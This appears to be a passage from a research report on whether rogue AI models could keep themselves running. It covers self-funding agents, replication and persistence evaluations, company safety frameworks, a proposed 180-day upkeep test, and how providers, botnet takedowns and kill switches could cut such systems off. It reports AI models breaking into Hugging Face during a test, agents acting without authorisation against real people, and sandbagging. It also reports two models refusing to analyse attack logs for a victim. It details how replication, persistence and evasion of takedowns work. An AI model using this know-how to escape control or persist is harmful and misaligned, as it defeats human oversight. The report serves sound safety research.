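Some developers have built agents to pay for themselves. In February 2026 Sigil Wen released Automaton, software that gives an agent a cryptocurrency wallet from which it pays for its own server and inference. The agent switches to cheaper models as its balance falls, and it stops when the money runs out. Wen promoted it as the first AI to earn its own existence. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected that an agent relying on models from OpenAI and Anthropic was hardly sovereign. The agent has only the scaffold,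 not the models themselves, so those companies could stop it by refusing its requests.

Automaton's design shows that software can handle the payments, but not that an agent can earn enough to make them. Anyone can see payments on a public blockchain, but a deposit from the developer looks much like one from a customer. To show that an agent earns enough, a developer would have to report income from strangers separately from gifts and starting funds, list the full costs of inference and hosting, and record what people did to help.

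An earlier agent, the chatbot Truth Terminal, became rich through a gift and a speculative boom, which few other agents could count on. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to the chatbot, which had an account on the social network X. Its holdings later rose sharply in value because other people created and traded a cryptocurrency associated with it. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, managed the account and the wallet.

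A rogue model might not need any income for a few months, though, if it started with money from a helper or from theft. At two dollars an hour per GPU, the $100,000 that Luna received would rent one GPU for more than five years, or eight for about eight and a half months.

### Writing a script instead

An ACME client can renew a server's certificate without the agent's help. An agent that sets up such programs needs far less continuing competence than one that does each chore itself.

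Setting up a renewal program is the kind of task that models do best, because it is short, technical and easy to check. Let's Encrypt runs a public test service for getting certificates, where an agent can try, read the error message and try again until the program works. If the agent succeeded only half the time and its attempts were independent, the chance of five failures in a row would be about 3 per cent. A 50 per cent success rate may therefore be enough for a job that has to go right once before a deadline, though it is far too low for a chore that must go right every month.

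After that, the model's memory lapses and false beliefs matter much less. The program doesn't read the agent's notes, can't be persuaded to give anything away and costs almost nothing to run. The same approach works for payments from a funded account and restarting the model after a reboot.

Scripts handle only what their author expected. They can't answer an unfamiliar question from a provider, persuade a bank to unblock a card or find a paying customer. They can also fail without anyone noticing. For example, a certificate renewal program can report success while visitors still receive the old certificate. An agent can reduce that risk with a second script that tests the server from outside and alerts the agent when something is wrong. The agent then has to diagnose an unfamiliar fault perhaps a few times a year, and it needs enough time and money left to fix the problem.

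## What autonomy evaluations test and what they leave out

Software tasks and AI-run shops give only indirect evidence about upkeep because they were not designed to study rogue models. Several groups have built evaluations specifically for autonomous replication, which should give more direct evidence. Nearly all of them measure whether an agent can get a copy running. Judging by their published descriptions, none of the main ones has an agent maintain a server long enough to receive a bill.

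### METR's twelve tasks

In the 2023 paper that defined ARA, Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents, three built on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude. Each agent attempted 12 tasks, and nine of the 48 runs succeeded. All four agents found a password stored on a computer, and some made a phone call, listed news headlines or looked up a figure on Wikipedia.

One of the two harder tasks relevant to persistence was to set up GPT-J, an early open-weight model, on a server rented from AWS. METR supplied an AWS account with the necessary permissions, so the agent didn't have to open an account, ask for a quota or pay. No agent completed the task, although one started a large server and downloaded some relevant code.

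The other task was to make the agent's scaffold restart within five minutes if the server rebooted or it stopped by accident. All four agents failed. Two never started the scheduling program their solutions relied on, and one got stuck trying to contact a hosting company's support staff. The Claude agent guessed wrongly where the scaffold was. While testing its solution, it issued a command that would have shut down its own scaffold if METR hadn't replaced it with a dummy program.

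Current agents would probably find the restart task easy. The suite's scores are more out of date than its design. METR deliberately chose tasks that were easier than ARA, so an agent capable of ARA should pass most or all of them. Failing them was therefore good evidence that an agent wasn't capable of ARA, which made the suite suitable for 2023, when the agents failed. Passing would have been much weaker evidence that an agent was capable of ARA.

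METR also found that agents often couldn't create accounts with web services such as email providers. It gave them login details for most tasks so that this obstacle wouldn't prevent it from measuring their other skills. This was sensible, but it meant that most of the suite didn't test account creation, one of the main operational dependencies.

### Copying onto a machine that somebody else provides

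Later evaluations tested copying from start to finish. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that two open-weight models could replicate themselves, one in half of its trials and the other in nine out of ten. A larger study by the same group, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested 32 models ten times each. Eleven succeeded at least once, including a 14-billion-parameter model that succeeded in three trials.

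The original and the copy ran on one physical server with eight GPUs, in separate containers, which are isolated environments that behave much like separate computers. The researchers gave the agent login details for a simplified version of Google Cloud's authorisation system, which then provided the second container. The agent had to transfer its files, work out which software packages were missing and start both the model and the scaffold. A trial succeeded if the copy was running and answered a greeting.

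Small models had 40 minutes and larger ones two hours, after which the researchers deleted both containers. Pan and colleagues compared this limit to the time before a human supervisor notices that an AI is escaping. The limit makes the evaluation a reasonable test of how fast a model can escape, but not of what happens to the copy a week later.

In tests that Air and colleagues published in May 2026 for the non-profit Palisade Research, the agent also had to take control of a deliberately vulnerable machine before copying a model onto it. The success rate rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

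Claude and GPT models copied an open-weight Qwen model rather than themselves, because their own weights were on their developers' servers. The results therefore show that Claude Opus 4.6 can install a large model on a new machine, but not that it can steal its own weights.

Nearly all the improvement in Claude's results came from ordinary system administration, such as moving large files and getting inference software to work, rather than from hacking. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs, but transferred the weights in only eight and produced a working copy in only two. Claude Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs and produced a working copy in 29. This administrative work is closer to upkeep than anything else in the test, although it took place over minutes or hours rather than months.

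In a further experiment, a Qwen model copied itself from one machine to three others in succession, on three continents, in two hours and 41 minutes, before the researchers stopped it. They wrote that such a copy "has no external dependencies once the transfer completes". That is true of inference, but each copy still depended on Palisade's rental of its machine and would have gone down when the rental ended. If the machines had belonged to real victims, the owners would have been paying for them, at least until they noticed the intrusion.

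The break-in was also much easier than a real one. Each target had suitable GPUs, no defences and a single known kind of flaw, and the agent knew its address. Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable machines with GPUs would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

### Persistence on one machine

The benchmark *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) does include persistence in its definition of replication, and ranks it from 0 to 5. At level 0, the copy stops when the program that started it stops. At level 1, it continues in the background, and at level 2, the machine restarts it on a schedule. At higher levels, the copy is attached more and more deeply to the operating system and finally to the hardware.

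The benchmark's five tasks go up to level 2. Eight models attempted each task and succeeded in 26 of the 40 attempts. The containers had about two gigabytes of memory and one gigabyte of disk space, far too little for a capable model's weights, so the agents copied only code.

This scale measures how firmly a program is attached to one machine, not how long it will run. A program at level 5 would still stop when the hosting company ended the rental. Raizada and colleagues acknowledge that the higher levels often require an agent to acquire computing power, and therefore money. They left this out because financial access and purchasing are hard to simulate.

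The overall score is also a poor measure of persistence, because it rewards speed and low resource use as well as success. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed all five, yet both scored 52.76. Gemini 2.5 Pro also passed all five but scored only 7.58, because it was slow and exceeded its resource budget on some of them. An agent that carefully checks its work would score badly, though it might well keep a server running for longer.

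### Getting resources and keeping access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers more of the dependencies than any other evaluator. Its benchmark, RepliBench, includes tasks that resemble passing a know-your-customer check and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 RepliBench tasks. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60%. AISI doesn't seem to have published newer scores.

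The best models did well at obtaining computing power and money, and worse at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by a large group of experts, concluded that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. This suggests that a rogue model could struggle with routine transactions as well as technical work.

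The most likely explanation is that the RepliBench tasks are simplified, as AISI stresses, and that simplification reduces the difficulty of some tasks much more than others. Copying files between two machines is much the same task in a laboratory as anywhere else, but a mock identity check involves no bank and no fraud team that might review the account a month later. AISI's ranking of the four skills may therefore reflect the tests as much as the models. The ranking is also out of date for copying, because Claude improved greatly at it between the Palisade tests of Opus 4 and Opus 4.6.

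How an evaluation counts successes also matters. Air and colleagues note that in the original RepliBench study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but a task counted as passed if any one of ten attempts succeeded. A model that succeeded on only 6.7% of attempts would reach 50% on this measure, because 1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5. The measure is useful for finding out whether a model can ever do something dangerous, but poor for finding out whether it can pay an invoice every month.

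### When the machine goes away

The closest thing to a published test of persistence is in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Each agent was in charge of an online service that ran on a cluster, a group of machines managed together. An automated process kept reducing the number of running copies of the service. The agent's instructions warned that this might happen and told it to keep the service available.

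Starting more copies in the same place worked only until the process removed them. The agent had to notice this and set up a separate version of the service elsewhere in the cluster. Of 21 model variants, 14 never did so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, succeeding in 70% of runs, followed by DeepSeek-V3 with 50%.

Many agents understood they were losing copies and responded promptly, but with the wrong remedy. Qwen2.5-72B kept restoring the original service to nine copies each time the number fell. Other agents found the right solution but didn't realise they had finished. Claude 3.7 Sonnet once set up a working replacement, saw that the original was still shrinking, and created another replacement it didn't need. On rented servers, an extra replacement would add to the bill.

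These results support the worry that repeated attempts may all fail for the same reason. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are probably much too low for current ones. The agent also had permission to use the whole cluster and paid nothing for it. It needed to find a technical way round the problem, but not a new provider, a new account or more money.

### Dependencies in each evaluation

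The table shows how each evaluation treated four of the things that a model on a rented server would need.

| Evaluation | Server and processors | Account and identity checks | Payment | Restart or loss of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues, 2023 | Real, through a supplied AWS account | Supplied for most tasks | Debit card supplied for one task | One restart task, with a dummy program |
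| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Containers on one server | Simplified login with supplied details | Absent | A shutdown command, in an extra scenario |
| Raizada and colleagues, 2025 | Small containers | Absent | Absent | Scheduled relaunch |
| AISI, RepliBench | Simplified | Simplified | Simplified | Keeping access to a machine |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Supplied cluster | Absent | Absent | Repeated removal of copies |
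| Air and colleagues, 2026 | Containers; real rented machines in one experiment | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Certificates, domain names and quotas play little or no part in any of these evaluations. Expiring credentials appear only in the Fudan study, and almost incidentally. The access token there had an expiry time, but the agent needed it only once, to get the second container.

Researchers had good reasons to simplify upkeep. A test of copying is easier to interpret if a declined card can't interrupt it, and few universities would let an experimental agent open accounts with real banks. As a result, the evaluations that test copying most realistically also simplify upkeep the most.

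### Hours instead of months

Most evaluations seem to end before anything the AI depends on can expire. The longest trials in the Fudan study took two hours, and Palisade's chain of copies took less than three.

Suppose an agent has 40 upkeep tasks due each year, spread evenly. A run of two hours and 41 minutes has about a 1.2 per cent chance of including one of these deadlines, so a hundred runs would include roughly one. Monthly billing cycles, six-day certificates and a provider's 30-day warning period all last far longer than a single run.

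There are exceptions, such as an access token that lasts only an hour or a small prepaid balance that could run out during a run. But evaluators normally supply enough credit for the experiment and credentials that outlast it, because a lapse would otherwise look like a fault in the test.

Longer runs alone wouldn't be enough to test upkeep. Agents have run shops for months, but people maintained the agents' own servers and accounts. An evaluation measures upkeep only if the agent is responsible for it and a missed task can take the agent offline.

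### What the safety frameworks require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. All three once set thresholds for autonomous replication, or for autonomy more broadly, but have since given it a smaller role in their frameworks.

Air and colleagues describe how Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed its approach to autonomous replication. At first, the policy treated this capability as a reason to apply ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards. Version 2.0, in 2024, made it a checkpoint that didn't by itself require those safeguards. Version 3.0, in 2026, removed it from the ASL-3 capability thresholds.

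Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) separates "tracked" categories, which can delay a model's release, from "research" categories, which the company is still studying. It lists autonomous replication and adaptation as a research category. This capability was previously part of a broader tracked category called Model Autonomy. OpenAI said it made the change because its account of how replication would cause harm was not yet mature enough. For research categories, the company commits to developing such accounts, working on better tests and sharing summaries of its findings where feasible.

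OpenAI's definition comes closer to describing persistence than most. It covers the ability to survive, resist shutdown and acquire resources to maintain the model's own operations. But it also requires illegal activities that together cause severe harm, which the framework defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that kept itself running for a year without harming anyone would not meet the definition.

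Google DeepMind (2024) made autonomy one of the four domains in the first version of its framework. The threshold was a model that could acquire resources and use them to run and sustain more copies of itself on rented hardware, which is very close to the ability this report examines. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has domains for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research and misalignment. The capability levels in the last of these cover stealth, situational awareness and the ability to do AI research. None of the named levels is for self-replication.

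The companies still recognize the wider concern. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts the inability to reliably shut down a model as part of "loss of control", one of the risks it covers. Companies can also do research without a threshold, and Anthropic staff published the October 2026 study of replication on household devices. But if a company has no threshold, it can release a model without finding out how long the model could keep itself running. Companies have relaxed these rules while success on replication tests has risen sharply.

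One of OpenAI's five conditions for tracking a capability is that it must be measurable, with tests that closely follow the potential for harm. Better evidence on persistence would help meet that condition, whatever the results.

### A test that lasts for months

Filling the gap would require an evaluation in which time passes, failures occur without warning, and the agent can lose the server it runs on. Nobody seems to have published such an evaluation, though the components needed to build one exist.

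The agent would begin with a working server that holds its weights, some money, a mailbox, and open accounts with a hosting company, a bank, a domain registrar and a few other services. Its task would be to keep the server running for 180 days. All the companies would be simulated inside a closed network. Most could be simple programs that apply real providers' published rules, such as suspension after a set number of days without payment. Language models could play the support staff.

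Others have already built similar test environments. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), language models simulated every part of the environment, so nothing the agent did could affect the real world. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software meant to rent its own servers and pay for them in bitcoin. The researchers tested it on replicas of the Bitcoin network and a server market, using the same code they intended to deploy.

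A simulated clock would jump from one event to the next, so 180 days might take a few days of real time. The agent would work only when something woke it, such as an email, an alert from one of its scripts or a reminder it had set. If it had arranged none of these, the clock would keep running, and an unpaid bill would lead to a warning, then suspension and finally deletion. This would test whether the agent remembers its tasks as well as whether it can do them.

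The designers would add faults at dates the agent doesn't know in advance, for example:

- The bank replaces the payment card, and the next automatic payment fails.
- The hosting company asks a question about the account and allows a week for the answer.
- A renewal program reports success, but the server goes on using the old certificate.
- A provider cancels an access key by mistake.
- The server reboots after a hardware repair.

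The main score would be the time to unrecovered failure, which is how long it takes until the server is down and the agent has no way left to restore it. A server that goes down for a day and comes back would not count as a failure. Unlike a count of completed tasks, this score would account for grace periods and second attempts.

Some runs would still be going on day 180, and leaving them out would make the agent look worse than it is. A standard solution is to divide the number of failures by the total time that all the servers ran:

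failure rate = failures / total days running

Suppose that 8 of 20 runs fail, on day 90 on average, and the other 12 last the full 180 days. The runs total 8 × 90 + 12 × 180 = 2,880 days, so the rate is one failure per 360 days. The formula assumes that this rate is constant. If most failures came in the first month, or all at the first card replacement, a graph of how many servers remained each day would show the pattern better than a single number.

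A small number of runs can show that an agent is unreliable, but not that it is very reliable. If an agent lasted 180 days in each of 20 runs, its true chance of surviving that long could still be as low as 86 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the chance is at least 95 per cent would take 59 runs without a failure, and showing that it is at least 99 per cent would take 299.

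The result would also need baselines. One would be a server with automatic payments and renewal scripts but no agent, since scripts alone might keep it running for months. If the agent lasted no longer than this server, its judgement would be adding nothing to its persistence. Another baseline would be a human administrator facing the same events.

Evaluators should test separately whether an agent can fund itself. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) treats an agent as self-funded when its expected revenue covers its costs, including inference, storage and the services it uses. An evaluator could give one group of agents enough money for the whole period and require another group to earn it. The second group's result would depend heavily on how generous the simulated customers were, so evaluators should not combine the two results into one score.

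A third version of the test could let the agent rent more servers, and measure how long at least one copy keeps running. It should include at least one fault that affects every copy, such as the loss of a shared payment card. Otherwise, the test would reward making many copies even if a single fault could stop them all.

### Cost

Cost is mainly an objection to months-long tests that run in real time. Air and colleagues put the price of an A100 at $1 to $2 an hour, and of the two H100s their larger model needed at $5 to $8 an hour in total. A test that ran continuously for 180 days would take 4,320 hours. With a simulated clock, an agent that woke a hundred times and worked for half an hour each time would need only 50 hours.

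| Hardware | One run in real time | One run with a simulated clock | Twenty simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One A100 | $4,320–8,640 | $50–100 | $1,000–2,000 |
| Two H100s | $21,600–34,560 | $250–400 | $5,000–8,000 |

Testing the largest models would cost several times more, but the computing would still be cheap by the standards of a leading AI company. Most of the money would go on staff to build convincing mock providers and check whether the agent or a bug in the simulation caused each failure.

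### Realism

Mock providers are a more serious problem because an identity check in a simulation is only as strict as its designers make it. This is why RepliBench and the *International AI Safety Report* can give such different impressions. Starting the agent with accounts that are already open avoids part of the difficulty, but the test would then measure only whether the agent can keep accounts, not whether it can open them.

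Designers can also include only the failures they have thought of. Nobody at O2 knew about the certificate that took its network down in 2018, and an engineer building a mock telephone company would have left it out too. Such omissions make a simulation too easy, but evaluators would probably also make it too hard by including more faults than a real server would have in six months, to learn more from each run. An agent that survived 120 simulated days might therefore last much longer or much less than that in reality. The test would be more reliable for comparing agents or finding out which faults stop them.

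Tests on a few real servers could help to calibrate the simulation. A laboratory could leave an agent in charge of a small server for six months, using accounts openly held in the laboratory's name with providers that had agreed to take part. The laboratory would have to restrict the agent to those providers. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber evaluation in the summer of 2026 that gave agents access to the open internet, and in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. An agent that must earn money and keep its accounts open for months would have more opportunities to cause harm than one solving a security puzzle.

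### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it realises it is being tested. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its past evaluations for signs of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). It found no model that reasoned openly about trying to underperform, but in a few cases models noticed the evaluation and acted differently.

A six-month simulation would contain many clues that it wasn't real. Support staff would answer within seconds, the news would stop, and every company would have an oddly small website. Designers could fix some of these, but probably not all.

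The risk of sandbagging is smaller here than in a test of whether a model wants to escape. The agent has the ordinary job of looking after a server at its owner's request, and doing it well reveals nothing the agent would obviously want to hide. This framing should also reduce refusals, which ran as high as 78% in one set of Palisade's experiments. But a model that knew how developers would use the result might still have a reason to fail, and that error would be dangerous because upkeep would look like a stronger barrier than it is. To deal with sandbagging, OpenAI's framework proposes that evaluators either find a way to draw out the model's full ability or assume a cautious upper limit on what it could have done.

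Even a model that is trying to succeed could fail for reasons other than a lack of ability. Kinniment and colleagues warned in 2023 that their results applied only to the agents they had built, and that better scaffolding or further training might produce much more capable agents from the same models. Pan and colleagues later argued that some company evaluations had underestimated models for this reason. An agent that lost its server on day 40 might need only a better reminder tool. A run of 180 days would be harder to dismiss, although a sceptic could still say that the mock providers had been too lenient.

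## Cutting off a running system on purpose

A hosting company can close an account that has no unpaid bills, so an agent that handled every routine task correctly for 180 days could still lose its server in an afternoon. Unlike a lapse, a revocation requires someone to single out one customer. Most providers can switch a service off quickly, so the delay comes mainly from finding the right account and deciding to act.

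### What each company can withdraw

| Who | What it can withdraw | How fast, once it decides | Usual ground | What it must know first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud or hosting provider | Servers, stored files, the whole account | Minutes | Customer agreement or court order | Which account |
| Registrar or registry | Domain name | Minutes, plus up to a day or two for other computers to notice | Registration agreement, ICANN's abuse rules or court order | The name, and evidence of abuse |
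| Certificate authority | Certificate | Minutes; industry rules allow 24 hours or five days | Industry rules and customer agreement | Which certificate, and a reason the rules recognise |
| Bank, card company or stablecoin issuer | Card, account or balance | Seconds to hours | Customer agreement, fraud rules, sanctions law | Card number, account or wallet address |
| Network operator | Traffic to one address, or a whole hosting firm's connection | Minutes | Acceptable-use policy or court order | The address or the firm |

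Hosting providers have the most direct power to cut off a running system. The AWS customer agreement lets the company suspend an account immediately if the customer's use poses a security risk, may be fraudulent or could make AWS liable.

The other companies' powers are less direct. A bank can block a card in seconds, but the server paid for with that card keeps running until a bill fails and the warning period ends, which can take weeks. A network operator can cut the model off from its copies and from every service it uses, but the model can keep running on its processors. Revoking a certificate affects a model only if it serves the public.

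Since April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registrars to act promptly when they have evidence that a domain name is being used to spread malware, run a botnet or trick people into giving up passwords. The duty would not apply to a rogue model's domain if the model used it for none of these things, although the registrar's own terms might still allow the registrar to suspend the name.

The hardest condition to meet is usually that the company knows it is serving a rogue system. Hosting companies don't normally inspect what customers run, and from outside, a GPU running a rogue model looks much like one running a start-up's chatbot. The bank sees only a monthly charge from a cloud company.

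### Three botnets

The nearest precedent for cutting off software that spreads and resists removal is the takedown of a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under remote control. The computers usually receive commands from a few servers, so investigators try to seize those servers or the domain names that lead to them.

Conficker, a worm that spread among Windows computers from November 2008, was difficult to cut off. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how each infected computer generated a list of 250 domain names a day and tried them for new instructions. The worm's author had to register only one. Microsoft, ICANN, domain registries, anti-virus companies and researchers formed a group to register or block all 250 each day before the author could use them.

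The author then wrote a version that, from 1 April 2009, generated 50,000 domain names a day with more than 100 endings, many of them national. The group had less than three weeks to arrange with over 100 countries to block them. Each computer tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so missing a single name would have let the author reach about 1 per cent of the computers that day. But the new version could also pass updates directly from one infected computer to another, without using a domain name.

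The blocking mostly worked. The worm's author moved nearly a million computers to the new version but lost control of most of the others. Removing the worm from people's computers went much worse, and the group considered this its biggest failure. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million machines still carried the worm in September 2014, long after its operators had abandoned the botnet. Several countries had set up national centres to help owners clean their computers, but these had no visible effect on the rate of removal.

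Emotet, which spread by email and installed other criminals' malware, had infected more than 1.6 million machines, according to US Justice Department figures cited by the security company Trend Micro. *Operation Reacharound* (Paganini, 2021) reports that authorities from eight countries took control of at least 700 of its servers in January 2021. Police arrested two people, and in April German police led an operation that removed the malware from infected devices, according to NetSec.News.

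Emotet's activity fell to almost nothing and stayed there for about ten months. It began sending malicious emails again on 15 November 2021, and *Emotet Returns* (Duncan, 2021) documented this the next day. The gang had rolled out new control servers, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*. By early 2022, Palo Alto Networks again considered Emotet a prominent threat.

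The 2025 operation against Lumma, software that criminals rented to steal passwords and payment details, had a much shorter effect. Microsoft had counted over 394,000 infected Windows computers in the two months before the takedown, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Infamous Lumma stealer malware disrupted in global takedown*. In May, Microsoft and several governments seized or blocked more than 2,300 domain names and redirected 1,300 of them to Microsoft's servers. Cloudflare (2025), which carries traffic for many websites, also took part. SecurityWeek's *Lumma Stealer Malware Returns After Takedown Attempt* adds that the authorities took over the control panel through which customers used the software.

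Trend Micro saw the number of its customers' accounts targeted by Lumma dip only slightly in May and return to its usual level over June and July. Later that year, somebody published the names of Lumma's alleged core members, which seems to have hurt the business more than losing its domains did. Activity fell markedly and many of Lumma's customers moved to rivals such as StealC, but Trend Micro saw activity rising again from the week of 20 October.

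In June 2026, an international operation seized more than 300 servers belonging to StealC and two other tools, and froze over €41 million in cryptocurrency (Witts, 2026, *Europol, Microsoft, And Industry Partners Recover 27 Million Stolen Credentials*). It was the latest round of Operation Endgame, which began in 2024. SecuringIndustry's *Operation ENDGAME cracks down on ransomware* reports that the 2025 round already had to deal with new variants and successor groups that had appeared since the first round.

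Three cases are too few to show what makes a takedown last, but continued effort by the defenders seems to have helped. The group fighting Conficker kept blocking domains long after the first emergency. The police followed their seizure of Emotet's servers with arrests and a clean-up. Lumma's operators, by contrast, lost domain names they could replace.

### Where the comparison fails

Emotet and Lumma came back because people rented new servers and found new customers. A rogue model without a human helper would have to rebuild by itself. It might do this badly, given agents' mixed record at running shops.

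Some botnets, however, keep running without anyone to rebuild them. Mozi infected routers, video recorders and similar devices, each of which held a copy of the malware and could pass it on. In late 2023 somebody, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent the devices an update meant to remove it. Nearly two years later, *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) still found an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day, compared with around 17,000 in 2022. Mozi was spreading through the same old security flaws, with no sign of its original maintainers.

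Mozi could do this because it needs very little. It runs on cheap routers whose owners pay for the electricity and never check them. A small model on household devices, like those Zhou and Freeman studied, would be in a fairly similar position. A model that needs eight datacentre GPUs would not, because far fewer machines can run it and somebody is paying a large bill for each. Defenders would therefore have far fewer places to check.

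Cutting off communications would be less effective against a rogue model than it was against botnets. Computers infected with Conficker needed instructions from control servers, so defenders made millions of them largely harmless by taking over the domain names they used to reach those servers, without touching the machines themselves. A copy of a model that holds its own weights makes its own decisions, so cutting the copies off from one another would stop them from coordinating, but each would keep running.

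A single takedown also removes copies without necessarily changing how fast the survivors multiply. Suppose it removes 90 per cent of a lineage, which then has to grow tenfold to recover. At a net growth rate of g a month, this takes:

recovery time = ln 10 / g

In the earlier example of rented GPUs, copies appeared at a rate of 0.5 a month and stopped at 0.3, so g is 0.2 and recovery takes about eleven and a half months. Copies on household devices that doubled every five days would recover in about 17 days. Defenders would need to act only once or twice a year against the lineage on rented GPUs, but they would have to remove copies from household devices almost continuously.

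### Hosting firms that ignore complaints

Revocation depends on the hosting company being willing to act. Some firms, known as bulletproof hosts, attract criminals by ignoring complaints about their customers. Other companies then have to cut off the host itself.

In November 2008, network operators cut off McColo, a hosting firm in California whose customers included the controllers of Srizbi, one of the largest spam botnets. Spam fell sharply worldwide. The security company FireEye then registered the domain names that Srizbi's infected computers would try next to reach their controllers, which kept the controllers out for about two weeks. According to The Rendon Group, FireEye couldn't afford to continue, and the controllers regained their botnet.

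Governments now also use sanctions, which freeze a firm's assets and forbid banks and suppliers under their jurisdiction to deal with it. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host that had served the ransomware gang LockBit, and Dutch police took 127 of its servers offline. The EU sanctioned Stark Industries in May, and the United States sanctioned Aeza Group in July.

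The sanctions seem to have caused more rebranding than closure. The security company Recorded Future found that Stark had moved its internet addresses to other companies and carried on under new names, and that it had begun some of these changes before the EU acted. In November 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Hypercore, a British company that it said Aeza had used to move its operations after the July sanctions. This evidence is about the firms' addresses and names, and nobody seems to have published a good measurement of how much criminal activity fell.

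Such a host asks few questions, which might suit a rogue model, but these firms mainly sell ordinary servers. Few seem to offer the GPUs that a large model needs. A host that lost its bank and suppliers would also find it harder to buy GPUs.

### Who would notice

The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, is the best available example of how people discover a rogue AI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the models were apparently active on the open internet for several days before anyone stopped them. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and ended it two days later. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI did not confirm that its models had done it until about ten days after the break-in.

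Two of Anthropic's models refused to analyse the attack logs for Hugging Face because the logs contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, instead.

The victim noticed the damage, but the developer had the information needed to identify the attacker. With a rogue model, even the developer might not have that information, because the model would no longer be running on the developer's computers. RAND's *Infinite Potential*, which reports on a simulation of the US government's response to a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, found that identifying the attacker was a key need. A hosting company could suspend an account after a complaint about its address without learning that an AI model had been using it.

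Ordinary cybercrime has a working reporting route. In June 2026, the Dutch national cybersecurity centre described how a researcher had reported a botnet of at least 17 million devices to it (NCSC, 2026). The centre told the police, and together they acted against 200 servers. A report about a rogue model could follow the same route if the model was attacking people. The victim or a researcher would contact the national centre, which would go to the police and the hosting company. Somebody would also have to ask the AI developers whether they recognised the model.

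This chain would not start if the model attacked nobody. If it also paid its bills and earned money honestly, the only people with a reason to look for it might be its former developer's security staff, who would know that the weights had gone but not necessarily where.

### A customer who pays and breaks no rule

A cloud provider that learns one of its customers is a rogue model can usually end the contract lawfully, even if the account is in order. Private companies are generally free to choose their customers as long as they respect their contracts and the laws on discrimination and consumer protection. AWS's agreement, for example, allows it to terminate for any reason with at least 30 days' notice, but 30 days would give an agent plenty of time to copy itself elsewhere.

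The provider could suspend the account immediately only on grounds listed in its agreement, but a rogue model's account would often meet one of them. Opening an account with false details or somebody else's card breaks the rules. If the model had copied itself from its developer, the developer could complain that the server held stolen trade secrets. The provider might also decide that an AI model outside anyone's control is itself a security risk, and the wording of AWS's agreement seems broad enough to cover that.

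A rogue AI is difficult to cut off when its weights are openly available and it runs on an account that a willing helper opened under their own name. Legally, the helper is the customer, and running an open-weight model as an agent is an ordinary use of a cloud server. The provider may still drop the helper to avoid being named in the news as the host of a rogue AI, but that would be a commercial choice, and another provider could choose differently.

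### Plans for an emergency

Since the July incident, OpenAI has changed how it responds to apparently dangerous behaviour by its own models. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that an AI monitor alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI wants shutdown to become fully automatic for severe problems, and says the present system would have alerted its staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in.

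Operators have to detect a rogue system before they can deliberately cut it off. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring caught 8 of the attacks in all ten runs and missed 20 in all ten. For the cutoff itself, Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft sells a product called Agent Kill Switch, which lets businesses stop their own agents by blocking the credentials those agents are using. This is revocation as this report uses the term.

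These arrangements all depend on the operator controlling the computers or the credentials, so they don't reach a copy running on somebody else's hardware.

RAND, an American research institute, has studied the opposite extreme. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, assumes an AI that has spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe, and asks what the United States could do quickly and alone. The study considers three options:

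- **Nuclear explosions in space**, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions. Buildings might shield many of the computers, and other nuclear powers might take the explosions for an attack.
- **Shutting down the internet.** Twelve organisations run the root servers at the top of the domain name system, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. If all the root servers went down, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, but an AI could keep using numerical addresses. Disrupting the routing system would require control of nearly all the largest network operators, many of them abroad.
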